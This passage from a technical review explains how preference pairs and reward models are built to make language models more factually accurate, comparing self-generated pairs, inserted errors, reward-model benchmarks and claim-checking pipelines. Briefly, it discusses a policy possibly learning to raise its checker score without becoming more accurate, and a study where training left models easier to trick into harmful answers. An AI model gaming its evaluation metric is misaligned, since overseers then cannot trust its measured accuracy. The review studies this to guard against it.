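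Kang and colleagues also ran an experiment with reward models, which is closer to preference training. They collected biographies and plot summaries from Llama-2 7B and from GPT-3.5, a stronger OpenAI model. They gave each response 2 points for every supported claim and deducted 3 for every false one, then trained a separate Llama-2 7B reward model on each set. GPT-3.5 often scored high on topics unfamiliar to Llama-2, and the reward model trained on its responses overrated responses about unfamiliar topics. Llama-2's own responses on such topics were mostly wrong, so the reward model trained on them learned to give low scores there.

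| Training | True claims, biographies | True claims, plots |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's responses | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on the model's own responses | 64% | 80% |

The two reinforcement-learning policies stated about the same number of true facts but different numbers of false ones. Familiarity may not fully explain this, because the better reward model had also trained on text more like the text it scored. Still, the labelling method was the same for both, so the source of the responses made the difference.

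*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes another mechanism, in which the names in newly learned facts become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. In the pilot study, this would show up as false biographies that reuse names from the training set. Counting errors can't reveal this reuse.

### Rival explanations

The two DPO datasets in the pilot differ in where their responses come from, as well as in how familiar their facts are. In the self-generated pairs, both responses come from the same source, and the one with the higher FActScore is the chosen response. In the other dataset, every chosen response comes from one source and every rejected response from another, so the model can reduce the DPO loss by learning any habit that distinguishes the first source from the second.

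In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built preference pairs with GPT-4o's responses as chosen and the policy's own as rejected. A simple linear classifier could separate the two by a wide margin. During DPO, the loss dropped to nearly zero within the first few steps, whereas it fell slowly on pairs from the policy alone. The study was about safety, and training on the GPT-4o pairs left models much easier to trick into harmful answers.

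The pilot's results suggest that contrasting two sources matters. The retrieval-based texts contained unfamiliar facts in both experiments that used them. Compared with models trained on self-generated data, models trained on these texts scored 2.2 points lower after fine-tuning, which used no rejected responses, but 18.1 points lower after DPO. Such a contrast can also do harm when the model already knows the facts. In Yamamoto and Kawahara's experiments with reference answers, DPO lowered accuracy on one benchmark from 88.5% to 73.8%.

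The two explanations overlap, though. Biographies written from Wikipedia passages are full of names and dates that the model could not have supplied, so the sources also differ systematically in how readily they state such details. DPO would then amplify the habit that Lin and colleagues describe. A better test, which the pilot didn't include, would rank the retrieval-based biographies against each other by FActScore, so that both responses in a pair contain unfamiliar facts but share a style. If accuracy still fell, unfamiliar facts would be the more likely cause.

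The evidence that human-written answers make a model less accurate than its own samples do has weakened. In FLAME's main experiments, fine-tuning Llama-2 70B on human-written answers gave a FActScore of 44.7 on biographies, and using the model's own samples for fact-seeking instructions raised it to 49.5. When Amatya and colleagues retrained these models in 2026, they got 53.9 and 54.6, so the gap shrank from 4.8 points to 0.7. Their result suggests that the source has only a small effect in ordinary fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that there is none, because they had to rebuild some of the data and trained each model only once. They also didn't reproduce the retrieval pilot, where the effect was largest.

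The hypothesis is therefore plausible and well supported for short answers, but it is unclear how much it contributes to the pilot's result. Both explanations favor taking the two responses from the policy by default, since the facts are then mostly ones it can produce by itself and the responses share a style. Retrieved documents are then more useful for checking the responses than for writing them.

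### What self-generated pairs cannot supply

The policy can't supply an accurate response about something it has never learned. Yamamoto and Kawahara express the limit by splitting accuracy into two factors:

$$\Pr[\text{correct}] = \Pr[\text{stored}] \times \Pr[\text{correct}\mid\text{stored}]$$

A model's accuracy depends on the chance that its parameters hold a fact and the chance that it gives that fact when asked. Preference training mostly changes the second. If a model holds 60% of the facts in some field and gives 70% of those correctly, its accuracy is 42%, ignoring lucky guesses. Training on perfect preference pairs built from the model's own responses could raise that to 60%, but no further.

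For short answers, the limit appears as missing pairs. If each sample is right with probability $q$, independently of the others, then $n$ samples include at least one right and one wrong answer with probability

$$1 - q^n - (1-q)^n$$

If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $q$, the chance that ten samples include both a correct and an incorrect response is 99.8% for $q = 0.5$, about 18% for $q = 0.02$, and 1% for $q = 0.001$. Prompts that the policy always gets right produce no pairs either, so the dataset consists mostly of facts that the policy gets right some of the time.

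Facts that the model gets right only some of the time may be the most useful to train on. When Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on facts for which its most probable answer was correct under some prompts but not others, test accuracy was 43.6%, compared with 40.5% when they used facts it always got right. The gain came mainly from test questions about similarly half-known facts, where accuracy was 69.9% instead of 60.1%. They trained the model by imitation, not DPO, but the result suggests that a dataset doesn't lose much by leaving out what the model already knows well.

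Ten long biographies of an obscure person nearly always differ in factual precision, so they provide a preference pair, but even the best may be mostly false. The DPO experiment in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* used ten responses per prompt and kept the pair with the largest difference in precision. It dropped a prompt if no two responses of similar length differed by more than 0.1, which left 3,700 pairs from about 4,000 prompts. Under this rule, a biography with only 20% of its claims supported can still be chosen over one with 5%.

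A developer could add a minimum precision for the chosen response, but that would remove many obscure topics from the dataset. According to Kang, those topics determine how the model behaves when it doesn't know something. The developer could instead supply an admission of ignorance when no sample is good enough. Gekhman and colleagues tried this in fine-tuning by relabelling the unknown half of a dataset as "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of test questions at the early stopping point and 55.6% after 50 passes. It got 61.8% of those right both times, so the relabelling had removed the damage from long training.

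### Mixing sources, and teaching the facts first

Studies from 2025 suggest that combining the policy's responses with external ones works better than using either alone, but they mostly measure general quality. *AIR* (2025) compared several mixtures, using four responses from the policy and four from other models for each prompt. Pairing one of the policy's responses with each external one gave the best average score, 1.38 points higher than using only external responses and 2.56 points higher than using only the policy's. *InCo-DPO* (2025) also found that a combination worked best, scoring 2.5 to 4 points higher than the policy's responses alone. When the two sources weren't mixed, external responses did better in *AIR*, but the policy's own did better in *InCo-DPO*.

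*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) may explain such differences. It reports that self-generated responses help mainly on tasks with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics, and that the source matters little for open-ended tasks such as creative writing. This seems to favour self-generated pairs for accuracy, but mathematics is an imperfect guide because a model can work out a sum it has never seen but not a stranger's date of birth.

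Some of Wang and colleagues' results instead favor the better-informed source. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, three models scored 4 to 11 points higher when GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses than when both responses came from the policy. However, a reward model had ranked the policy's responses, and nobody had checked their claims. A model has also probably seen both the misconception and the correction many times, so this test provides little evidence about facts that the model has never learned.

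If the policy needs to learn new facts, developers can teach them before building the pairs. *PASTA* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) did this with 128 Japanese entertainment articles published after the policy's training data ended. Another model wrote 200 paraphrases of each article and 50 questions with answers. The policy trained first on the paraphrases, then on the answers, and finally on preference pairs in which the reference answer was chosen over the policy's own. In the first round, its accuracy rose from 2% to 14% after the paraphrases, 38% after the answers, and 67% after the preference pairs. On newly written questions about the same articles it was 54%, and the best result after further rounds was 82%. Fine-tuning on the answers alone reached only 22% after five rounds. Each figure comes from a sample of 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

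These pairs helped even though they contrasted two sources. Yamamoto and Kawahara's later work suggests this was because most of the rejected answers in *PASTA* were wrong, unlike those in the later experiments, so the preferred and rejected answers usually differed in accuracy as well as source. However, the gains concern only the articles that the model had studied, so they don't show whether it became more likely to invent answers about other events, which is the risk that Gekhman and colleagues measured.

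Once a model has stored the facts, preference pairs can draw them out with relatively little training data. In the later work, 10.9 million tokens of preference data, used with a modified loss, raised accuracy from 56.2% to 59.2% on questions about a set of stories. Yamamoto and Kawahara estimate that further training on documents would have needed about 409 million tokens to achieve the same gain.

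### Which prompts to use

Accuracy labels make sense only for prompts that call for facts. Lin and colleagues used a fine-tuned Llama-2 70B to classify prompts by whether an answer needed factual knowledge from Wikipedia. Of 3,200 instructions from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, 1,013 counted as fact-seeking. These included a request for a brief history of coffee, but not one for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. The sorting was rough, since a request to solve a cubic equation also counted as fact-seeking.

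Removing the classifier from fine-tuning slightly lowered both the FActScore for biographies (from 49.5 to 48.4) and the win rate against a standard model (from 51.2% to 47.6%). Removing it from DPO, so that accuracy pairs were built from every instruction rather than only fact-seeking ones, raised the FActScore from 45.0 to 46.8 but lowered the win rate from 51.7% to 46.8%. The classifier's main benefit in DPO was therefore to protect general helpfulness.

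Lin and colleagues also tried to classify the sentences within each response, so that an opening such as "Of course" would not count as a claim. This lowered the FActScore to 42.9, probably because the sentence classifier made too many mistakes.

Classification can also fail on more varied prompts. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* used a language model to find fact-seeking questions in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, but the selection was noisy and included many low-quality prompts. The paper instead used Llama 4 to write 7,000 new prompts, giving it WildChat prompts as examples of what people ask and questions from the LongFact benchmark as examples of what needs a factual answer. It used 3,000 of the new prompts for fine-tuning and the other 4,000 for DPO and reinforcement learning.

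Synthetic prompts are cleaner, but the model that writes them influences how obscure the topics are. For the pilot study, Lin and colleagues sampled people evenly across nationalities, professions and degrees of rarity, so that the training set included obscure figures as well as famous ones. Open-ended prompts have no comparable list of topics to sample from. Developers can still check the spread of topics afterwards by measuring how often the policy gets each one right in the responses they sample to build the pairs.

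## Can errors be inserted on purpose?

Developers can also make the rejected response by having a model change some facts in a correct one. They then don't have to wait for the policy to make a mistake or search a long response for one. They know the label in advance because the edited version is less accurate. The two responses share most of their wording, so there is little difference in style for the policy to learn.

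The overlap concentrates the training on the changed fact. Suppose the chosen response says that Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, and the rejected one is identical except that it says 1926. DPO compares the log-probabilities of the two responses, and each of these is a sum over the words. The words before the year follow the same text in both responses, so their terms cancel exactly:

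$$\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(1928\mid x,c)}{\pi_\theta(1926\mid x,c)}+\Delta$$

Here $c$ is the shared opening, and $\Delta$ collects the terms for the words after the year. Those words are the same in both responses and only the year before them differs, so $\Delta$ should usually be small. Most of the training signal then comes from the year, whereas in an ordinary pair it comes from every difference in wording.

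The label can still be wrong, though. The original claim may have been false, in which case the edit might even correct it, or the edit may leave a true claim true. To build *RM-Bench*, a test for reward models, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) started with 519 prompts that call for factual knowledge. GPT-4o wrote a response to each prompt and then a corrupted copy. Human annotators checked that the first was accurate and that the second contained a factual error. Only 183 pairs passed, or about 35%.

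### Errors that need no knowledge to spot

An inserted error trains a model to recognize accuracy only if the model needs the relevant knowledge to reject it. Here is a short correct answer, written for illustration:

> Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but a team at Oxford turned it into a drug around 1940. The drug was scarce at first because the mould produced only tiny amounts of it.

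The table shows two ways to change the date, the name and the causal claim.

| Claim changed | Error that takes knowledge to spot | Error that anyone can spot |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 1926 | 1948, after the Oxford team had made the drug |
| Name | "Almroth Wright" (Fleming's superior) in both sentences | "Almroth Wright" in the first sentence only, so Fleming appears from nowhere in the second |
| Cause | "because the mould grew only in the tropics" | "because the mould produced huge amounts of it" |

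A model could reject every error in the last column by checking whether the text makes sense. That skill is useful, but it wouldn't help the model reject the claim that Sydney is Australia's capital, because that claim is coherent.

Contradictions are hard to avoid because the facts in a response depend on one another. If an editor changes only one fact, the text may contradict itself. If the editor also changes everything that depends on it, the edited response contains more errors and is no longer a near copy of the original.

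An inserted error can easily be noticeable even to someone who doesn't know the facts. The instructions for RM-Bench, for example, include 23 worked examples of how to corrupt a sentence. One of them puts the Chinese city of Changchun in the wrong province, which takes some knowledge to notice. But it also changes the city's "winter sports" to "spring sports", which sounds odd even to someone who knows nothing about Changchun.

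### Two datasets with inserted errors

Chaduvula and colleagues used inserted errors to balance their dataset. They began with about 80,000 existing preference pairs and prompted a language model to insert two or three subtle errors into correct answers while keeping the answers fluent, confident and plausible. After merging the original and synthetic pairs, they sampled from each category of pair and applied the label swap described earlier. Of the final 45,000 pairs, 20,000 have a factual response chosen over an inaccurate one, 15,000 have two factual responses and 10,000 have two inaccurate ones.

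The paper doesn't report how many of the 20,000 pairs contain inserted errors, so its results can't show how much those errors contributed. Also, because the model has rewritten only the rejected response in a synthetic pair, the policy could learn to avoid that model's writing habits instead of the errors.

ConFide, a dataset of about 18,000 examples that Chen, Wang and Hu (2026), in *SFAD*, built from two existing collections, controls the changes more closely. Each response concerns a supplied document. The procedure splits the response into atomic claims, each with a subject, a relation and an object, and corrupts claims in one of three ways:

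- An entity swap replaces the object with another name from the same document.
- A numerical distortion shifts a number by a plausible amount.
- A relation inversion negates the link between subject and object.

The procedure then turns the claims back into fluent text to make the rejected response. To make the chosen response, it paraphrases the original if that was faithful to the document, and otherwise GPT-4o corrects it. Because both responses are rewritten, this dataset avoids the simplest giveaway in the other one, but the different kinds of rewriting may still leave different patterns in the text.

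Two of the paper's examples come from a news story about the footballer Yoshinori Muto. In one, an entity swap replaces Keio University, where Muto finished an economics degree, with Vitesse Arnhem, a football club. A reader can doubt that without seeing the document. Requiring a replacement of the same kind, such as a university for a university, would prevent this, but many documents mention only one university. The other example, a relation inversion, works better. In the original, a club president says that a transfer has nothing to do with a sponsorship deal, and in the corrupted version the transfer is a direct result of the deal. Both versions are plausible, so a reader needs the document to tell which is right.

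Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on several datasets and tested it on 200 cases where a document conflicted with what the model had learned in training. DPO on ConFide made the model follow the document more reliably than DPO on ConFiQA, an older dataset about such conflicts. The comparison favours ConFide somewhat, because the test cases came from the same collection as two thirds of its training examples.

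The three kinds of error and the rewriting of both responses carry over to a dataset about accuracy, but the labels don't, because they record only faithfulness to the document. The test also counts relying on memory as a failure, and memory is all a model has when it answers without a document. The result therefore doesn't show that such pairs make unaided answers more accurate. To adapt the method, a developer would need original claims checked against a reliable source, and somewhere else to find plausible replacements, such as a list of scientists in the same field.

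### Natural errors are harder to detect

The main evidence against inserted errors comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), another test for reward models. It gives a reward model four responses to a prompt, only one of which is right, and checks whether the right one gets the highest score. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. For the factuality set, the researchers took prompts from real conversations and collected responses from nine models. Some responses were natural, and others came from models instructed to make subtle factual errors. GPT-4o sorted the responses into accurate and inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate response in each group of four, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of cases where the two models disagreed.

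Malik and colleagues tried building the set with rejected responses that were all natural, all induced by the instruction, or a mixture. The natural ones were the hardest for reward models, and the team took this to mean that reward models are good at detecting induced errors. Using only natural errors left too few cases, so the final set combines 213 natural cases with 269 induced ones.

In one published example, the question is how Test cricket differs from one-day cricket. A rejected answer mentions a "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes, which sounds invented even to someone who has never watched a match. If many induced errors are like this, a reward model can reject them without knowing the subject.

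Another possible explanation is that natural errors often come from something false the writing model learned, and a reward model built on a similar model may have learned the same thing. Other models are more likely to catch an induced error, because the writing model was told to make it. The labels may also be less reliable for natural errors, since they come entirely from the two AI judges. The paper doesn't give the scores for the three versions, so the size of the difference is unknown. But the first two explanations both imply that inserted errors are a poor substitute for the mistakes a policy really makes.

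Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the newest scores on the factuality set in *Beyond Rubrics*. They tested general language models as judges, with and without Eval-Skill, a reusable set of judging instructions. They had a language model write the instructions using 100 cases from the set, then tested the judges on the rest. The table also includes some of the higher 2025 scores, which cover the full set.

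| Model | Year of result | Factuality score |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | 2025 | 87.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 2025 | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with Eval-Skill | 2026 | 84.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-8B with Eval-Skill | 2026 | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2026 | 52.2% |

Yue and colleagues did not test the strongest models of 2026, so these scores are not a ceiling.

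A rough calculation shows how far a model could get by recognizing induced errors alone. If it got all 269 induced cases right and guessed on the 213 natural ones, it would score

$$\frac{269 + 213/4}{482} \approx 67\%$$

The 69.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is barely higher, so it alone is weak evidence that the model can detect natural errors. The 84.4% with Eval-Skill is better evidence because, even if the model got every induced case right, it would need to get about 65% of the natural ones right to reach that score, assuming the tested cases have the same mix as the full set.

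Some of that success could still come from recognizing which model wrote a response, since stronger models write more of the accurate ones. Malik and colleagues checked this by building a version in which the same model wrote all four responses to a prompt. This version was not clearly easier or harder, and reward models' scores on the different versions were highly correlated, so authorship probably isn't the main cue.

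### Can reward models see past style?

RM-Bench tests this by varying style and accuracy separately. Its chat set consists of the 183 human-checked pairs, of which Yue and colleagues count only 129 as unique. GPT-4o produced each response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Comparing every accurate version with every inaccurate one gives nine comparisons per pair. In the normal setting, both responses have the same style. The accurate response is more elaborate in the easy setting and less elaborate in the hard setting, where a preference for elaborate text leads to the wrong choice. Random guessing scores 50% in all three settings.

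In one example, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a score of 4.48 to a correct one-sentence description of Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement", a different quantum effect, made the description false but lowered the score only to 4.47. A longer version of the false description scored 4.66.

The results below are for the chat set and date from 2024.

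| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 94.7% | 80.0% | 33.9% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 86.2% | 75.4% | 52.1% |
| Tulu 2.5 13B, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 87.6% | 54.3% | 12.6% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 72.9% | 82.7% | 80.3% |

A reward model that judged only accuracy would score about the same in each setting. The first model could often detect the inserted error when the styles matched, but style usually outweighed the error when the incorrect response had the preferred style. The model trained on Chatbot Arena votes scored close to chance when the styles matched, so it had learned little from those votes except a preference for elaborate responses.

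A high score in the hard setting doesn't prove that a model recognizes accuracy either, because a model that strongly prefers short responses would score high without knowing the facts. SOLAR did better in the hard setting than in the easy one, which suggests a mild preference for short responses. The normal score is therefore the best single measure, though even in that setting the styles don't match perfectly. Inserting errors into the detailed responses also made them about 16% longer, raising the average from 351 tokens to 406.

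The preference for length has since reversed in some reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which they describe as the leader on RewardBench 2. They used a model to lengthen correct answers to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477 without changing the result. An older reward model favoured the longer versions, but several newer ones penalized them, and so chose an incorrect answer more often when the correct one was long. Developers had curated the training data for these newer models to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. Such models might do well in RM-Bench's hard setting because they penalize length rather than because they detect errors.

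Fein and colleagues also found that all five models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer was the hedged one, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The scores the models gave also depended on how closely a response matched the style of particular language models. This is a risk for inserted errors when a single model rewrites all the rejected responses, because those responses may then share that model's style.

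### When inserted errors are worth using

Inserted errors are most useful for testing. The developer knows exactly which fact has changed, so a test can vary the style around it, as RM-Bench does, and measure the effects of the error and the style separately. This is rarely possible with natural errors because two natural responses differ in many ways.

Inserted errors can cover mistakes that are rare but serious. A policy might confuse milligrams with micrograms once in several thousand answers, and a developer who waited for natural examples would collect very few. ConFide's approach lets the developer choose how many errors of each type to include. Inserting errors also helps with prompts that the policy nearly always answers correctly, which provide few natural pairs.

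In that last case, though, the benefit depends on whether the pairs will train a policy with DPO or a reward model. The first DPO step gives every pair the same weight, including pairs whose error the policy would never make. If the policy's usual mistake is to date the discovery of penicillin to 1929, the year Fleming published it, a pair that contrasts 1928 with 1926 doesn't directly penalize that mistake. Such pairs are more useful for training a reward model, because it must score whatever the policy writes later in training, including errors the policy doesn't make yet.

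There is less reason to insert errors where natural ones are plentiful. Malik and colleagues trained a reward model on about 270,000 pairs of ordinary responses from many models, with GPT-4o choosing the better response in each pair. It scored 75.4% on their factuality set. The same base model scored 62.5% when trained on the 80,000 Skywork pairs that Chaduvula and colleagues started from. The datasets differ in size and much else, so the gap can't be attributed to any one cause, but the first result shows that a reward model can do fairly well on factuality without inserted errors.

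A developer who inserts errors can check for giveaways before training on them. The developer can have the model that inserted the errors rewrite some accurate responses without changing any facts, then compare a reward model's scores before and after. If the scores fall, the reward model is penalizing the rewriting itself. The developer can also test the reward model on natural errors held out of training, because a model that has only learned to recognize inserted errors will do much worse on them.

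## How are responses labelled by checking their claims against evidence?

The errors a policy makes on its own are not labelled, so a developer who wants to train against them has to find them first, usually with an automated pipeline. A language model splits each response into claims, a search finds evidence for each claim, and a model judges whether the evidence supports it. The response's score is the share of its claims that are supported, and the higher-scoring response in a preference pair is labelled as chosen.

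Three such pipelines are widely used. FActScore (2023) checks claims against Wikipedia. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, 2024) adapts FActScore's method to other topics and checks claims with Google Search. VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) also searches the web but checks only verifiable claims. Researchers still use VeriScore with newer models, as *Only Say What You Know* (2026) does with GPT-5.

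### One biography, three scores

Here is a short biography, written for illustration:

> Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris in 1951. He is a flutist with a tone like warm honey. He has performed at the Sydney Opera House.

Ma was born in Paris, but in 1955, and he plays the cello. Suppose that he has performed at the Opera House, and that concert listings on the web mention it but his Wikipedia article doesn't. If each pipeline works as designed, the labels come out like this:

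| Claim | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Paris | Supported | Supported | Unsupported (one claim with the year) |
| Born in 1951 | Unsupported | Unsupported | Same claim as above |
| Is a flutist | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Has a tone like warm honey | Unsupported | Unsupported | Not extracted |
| Has performed at the Sydney Opera House | Unsupported | Supported | Supported |
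| Score | 1/5 = 0.20 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 1/3 = 0.33 |

A pair depends only on which response scores higher, so the differences in score matter only because they affect some responses more than others. For example, a biography full of concert dates loses more points under FActScore than one that covers only birthplace and schooling, even if both are entirely true.

### Where each step goes wrong

FActScore has a model split a response into claims one sentence at a time, as *VeriFact* (2025) describes. A biography that names Paris correctly but gets the year wrong still gets credit for Paris, but splitting this way can leave a claim without its subject. Song and colleagues found the claim "His notable film credits include The Game" in FActScore's output for the actor Lanny Flaherty. A checker that already has Flaherty's article can guess who "his" refers to, but a web search for that sentence can't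 identify him.

SAFE adds a step that rewrites vague references and another that removes irrelevant claims. In Song's tests, the relevance check also removed claims worth verifying. Like FActScore, SAFE is designed to extract every claim, including "3.2 is a number". It split one statement about Longwood House into four claims: that the house is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. Each claim counts separately, so the score depends partly on how many claims the model splits a sentence into.

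VeriScore extracts only claims that describe a single event or state, together with the details needed to identify it. The model receives up to three earlier sentences and one later one, so that it can replace "he" with a name. Three raters compared VeriScore's claim lists with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments. They were told to choose the list with the most verifiable content, which VeriScore is designed to produce, so the result shows that it meets its own goal. The drawback is that a claim counts as supported only if all its parts are, so Ma's biography gets no credit for mentioning Paris.

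Errors in splitting responses into claims can be small. In *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, researchers inspected 120 segments and the claims a model had extracted from them. They found problems in 11, mostly minor, such as a slight change of meaning. Inconsistency between runs may matter more. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it returned identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

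The search for evidence can fail even when the claim is clear. VeriScore uses the claim as the search query and gives the judging model the titles, snippets and links of up to ten results, but not the full pages. Song's annotators found the first result informative for 35.6% of claims and the last for 13.3%. Lin and colleagues searched Wikipedia using the user's instruction instead of the individual claims, so they checked every claim in a response against the same ten passages.

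The choice of source affects scores even more. Amatya and colleagues rechecked claims from biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web. Precision fell by about 20 percentage points for the models that write long answers, and the ranking of the models changed. The article passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. The rest may include true claims that the article omits and false claims that a search snippet only appears to support. *MedScore* (2025) also found that the verification method greatly changes the scores of medical answers.

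### A good average can hide bad labels

The last step is to judge each claim. Min and colleagues compared several automatic checkers with human annotators on biographies from three systems of the time. The table shows the average factual precision, in percent, that each checker estimated for each system.

| Checker | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
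| ChatGPT without evidence | 82.1 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| ChatGPT with Wikipedia passages | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| LLaMA 7B with passages and a second test | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |

Without evidence, ChatGPT accepted far too many claims about people it had little information about. The second test in the last row hides each word of a claim in turn and measures how well that word can be predicted from Wikipedia's text. A claim has to pass both tests to count as supported.

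ChatGPT with passages was more accurate on individual claims, but most of its mistakes were wrongly approved claims, which raised the average scores it gave. The LLaMA checker made more mistakes, but they nearly cancelled out on two of the three systems. It could therefore be the better choice for ranking systems over hundreds of biographies. A preference pair compares only two responses, so mistakes are much less likely to cancel out. Developers who build pairs should therefore test a checker on individual claims and responses, not only on averages.

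Lin and colleagues tested the pipeline that labelled their preference pairs. They ranked responses by the number of errors the pipeline found in each, and compared that ranking with one based on human annotations. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was only 0.34, which means that, ignoring ties, the two rankings agreed on the order of about 67% of pairs of responses. Checking whole sentences instead of atomic claims lowered the correlation to 0.25.

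In the more recent audit by Amatya and colleagues, two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's labels. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. It mostly errs by rejecting true claims for which it found no support.

A rough calculation shows what these rates could mean for a pair. Suppose two responses each make 30 claims, and the checker accepts 18 in one and 15 in the other. The expected numbers of claims that really have support are

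$$18(0.97)+12(0.35)\approx 21.7 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 15(0.97)+15(0.35)=19.8$$

The measured gap of three claims shrinks to about two. If the checker's mistakes are independent, the higher-scoring response has about a 76% chance of being the better one. If the checker accepts 24 claims from one response and 15 from the other, that chance rises to about 99%. Both figures are probably too high, because real mistakes tend to cluster, for instance in responses about obscure topics. Still, the difference between them is a reason to prefer pairs with wide gaps.

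### Turning scores into pairs

A developer who has several scored responses to a prompt must decide which ones to pair. For example, four responses might have precisions of 0.90, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.40.

| Rule | Who used it | Pairs from this prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Every unequal pair | Tian and colleagues | 6 |
| Every pair at least 0.2 apart | Lin and colleagues, as a variant | 4 |
| Highest against lowest | Lin and colleagues | 1 |
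| Widest gap above 0.1 | *Learning to Reason for Factuality* | 1 |

The length limit in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* may exclude the pair with 0.90 and 0.40, leaving one with a smaller gap.

Tian and colleagues call their method FactTune. For $m$ prompts with $n$ responses each, it gives

$$m\binom{n}{2}-k$$

pairs, where $k$ is the number of ties. They had ten biographies for each of 296 people, so the upper limit is $296 \times 45 = 13{,}320$ pairs. They also had six answers to each of six questions about 150 medical conditions, for at most $900 \times 15 = 13{,}500$ more.

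The 13,320 pairs contain only 2,960 different biographies, each of which appears in up to nine pairs. The labels are therefore based on less checking than the number of pairs suggests, and one badly scored biography can produce several wrong labels.

The extra pairs also contribute less to training than their number suggests. In the first DPO step every pair has the same weight, so a response's total weight is the number of pairs in which it is chosen minus the number in which it is rejected. For ten responses without ties, the one ranked $i$-th gets a weight of $11-2i$. The best gets +9, the next +7, and the worst −9, while the middle two get only +1 and −1. Much of the training signal therefore comes from responses near the top and bottom, and pairing only the highest with the lowest already keeps some of it.

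This may help explain a result from Lin and colleagues. In their main method, they sampled four responses per prompt and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, which produced 3,315 pairs. Using every pair whose scores differed by at least 0.2 raised the number to 5,126, but the FActScore for biographies hardly changed (44.9 to 45.0), and the win rate on general instructions went from 51.7% to 50.7%. Ranking responses by a combination of factuality and general quality gave 6,340 pairs, a FActScore of 45.1 and a win rate of 50.1%. These differences are small enough to be noise, so the experiment gives no reason to think extra pairs from the same responses help.

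### What FactTune achieved

Tian and colleagues sampled the responses from Llama-1-7B, scored them with FActScore, and turned the scores into preference pairs in the same way for each task. They fine-tuned the policy on all the responses, good and bad, then applied DPO. The table compares the policy before and after DPO on 59 other people and 50 other medical conditions. For the chat model, "before" is the version Meta had already trained on human preferences.

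| Policy | Task | Correct claims | Errors | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 7B | Biographies | 13.78 → 14.81 | 12.16 → 3.75 | 56.8% → 81.2% |
| Llama-1 7B | Medical | 10.75 → 10.88 | 6.31 → 4.50 | 63.0% → 70.7% |
| Llama-2 7B | Biographies | 12.19 → 17.06 | 5.19 → 2.00 | 70.1% → 89.5% |
| Llama-2 7B | Medical | 11.75 → 12.53 | 6.75 → 3.47 | 63.5% → 78.3% |
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | Biographies | 19.03 → 19.94 | 6.41 → 4.06 | 74.8% → 83.1% |
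| Llama-2-Chat 7B | Medical | 9.63 → 9.38 | 5.50 → 5.25 | 63.6% → 68.2% |

Detail increased most in the Llama-2 biographies, where errors fell by 61% and correct claims rose by 40%, so the policy didn't become more precise just by writing less. The chat model's medical answers hardly improved, because on average each lost a quarter of an error and about as much correct information.

Two other methods did less well on the Llama-2 biographies. Altering the model's internal activations during generation gave a precision of 76.0%, and altering its choice of words gave 69.6%. Tian and colleagues also tested a variant of FactTune that uses the model's own confidence instead of evidence.

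Training and testing both used FActScore, so the policy might have learned to score higher without becoming more accurate. To check this, the researchers gave paid evaluators responses from the Llama-1 policy and the titles of the relevant Wikipedia articles, and the evaluators counted all the facts and the incorrect ones. By their count, precision also rose, from 0.582 to 0.846 for biographies and from 0.662 to 0.838 for medical answers. The gain measured with FActScore was close to the evaluators' for biographies (0.252 against 0.264) but overstated for medical answers (0.272 against 0.176).

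The training also changed the writing in ways nobody had selected for. Responses had simpler sentences and fewer casual phrases, and one biography gave accurate facts out of chronological order. GPT-4 rated the tuned model as less conversational than the original for 77.5% of 40 questions with Llama-1 and 65.6% of 32 questions with Llama-2. Some users may like the plainer style.

The larger limitation is the choice of topics. Everyone in the biography set was well known, every medical condition was common, and all of them had Wikipedia pages. Min and colleagues found that the precision of ChatGPT's biographies fell from 80% for the most frequently mentioned people to 16% for the least mentioned. FactTune's results therefore give little indication of how well it works for obscure people, about whom models make the most errors and a checker has the least evidence.

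### The cost of checking

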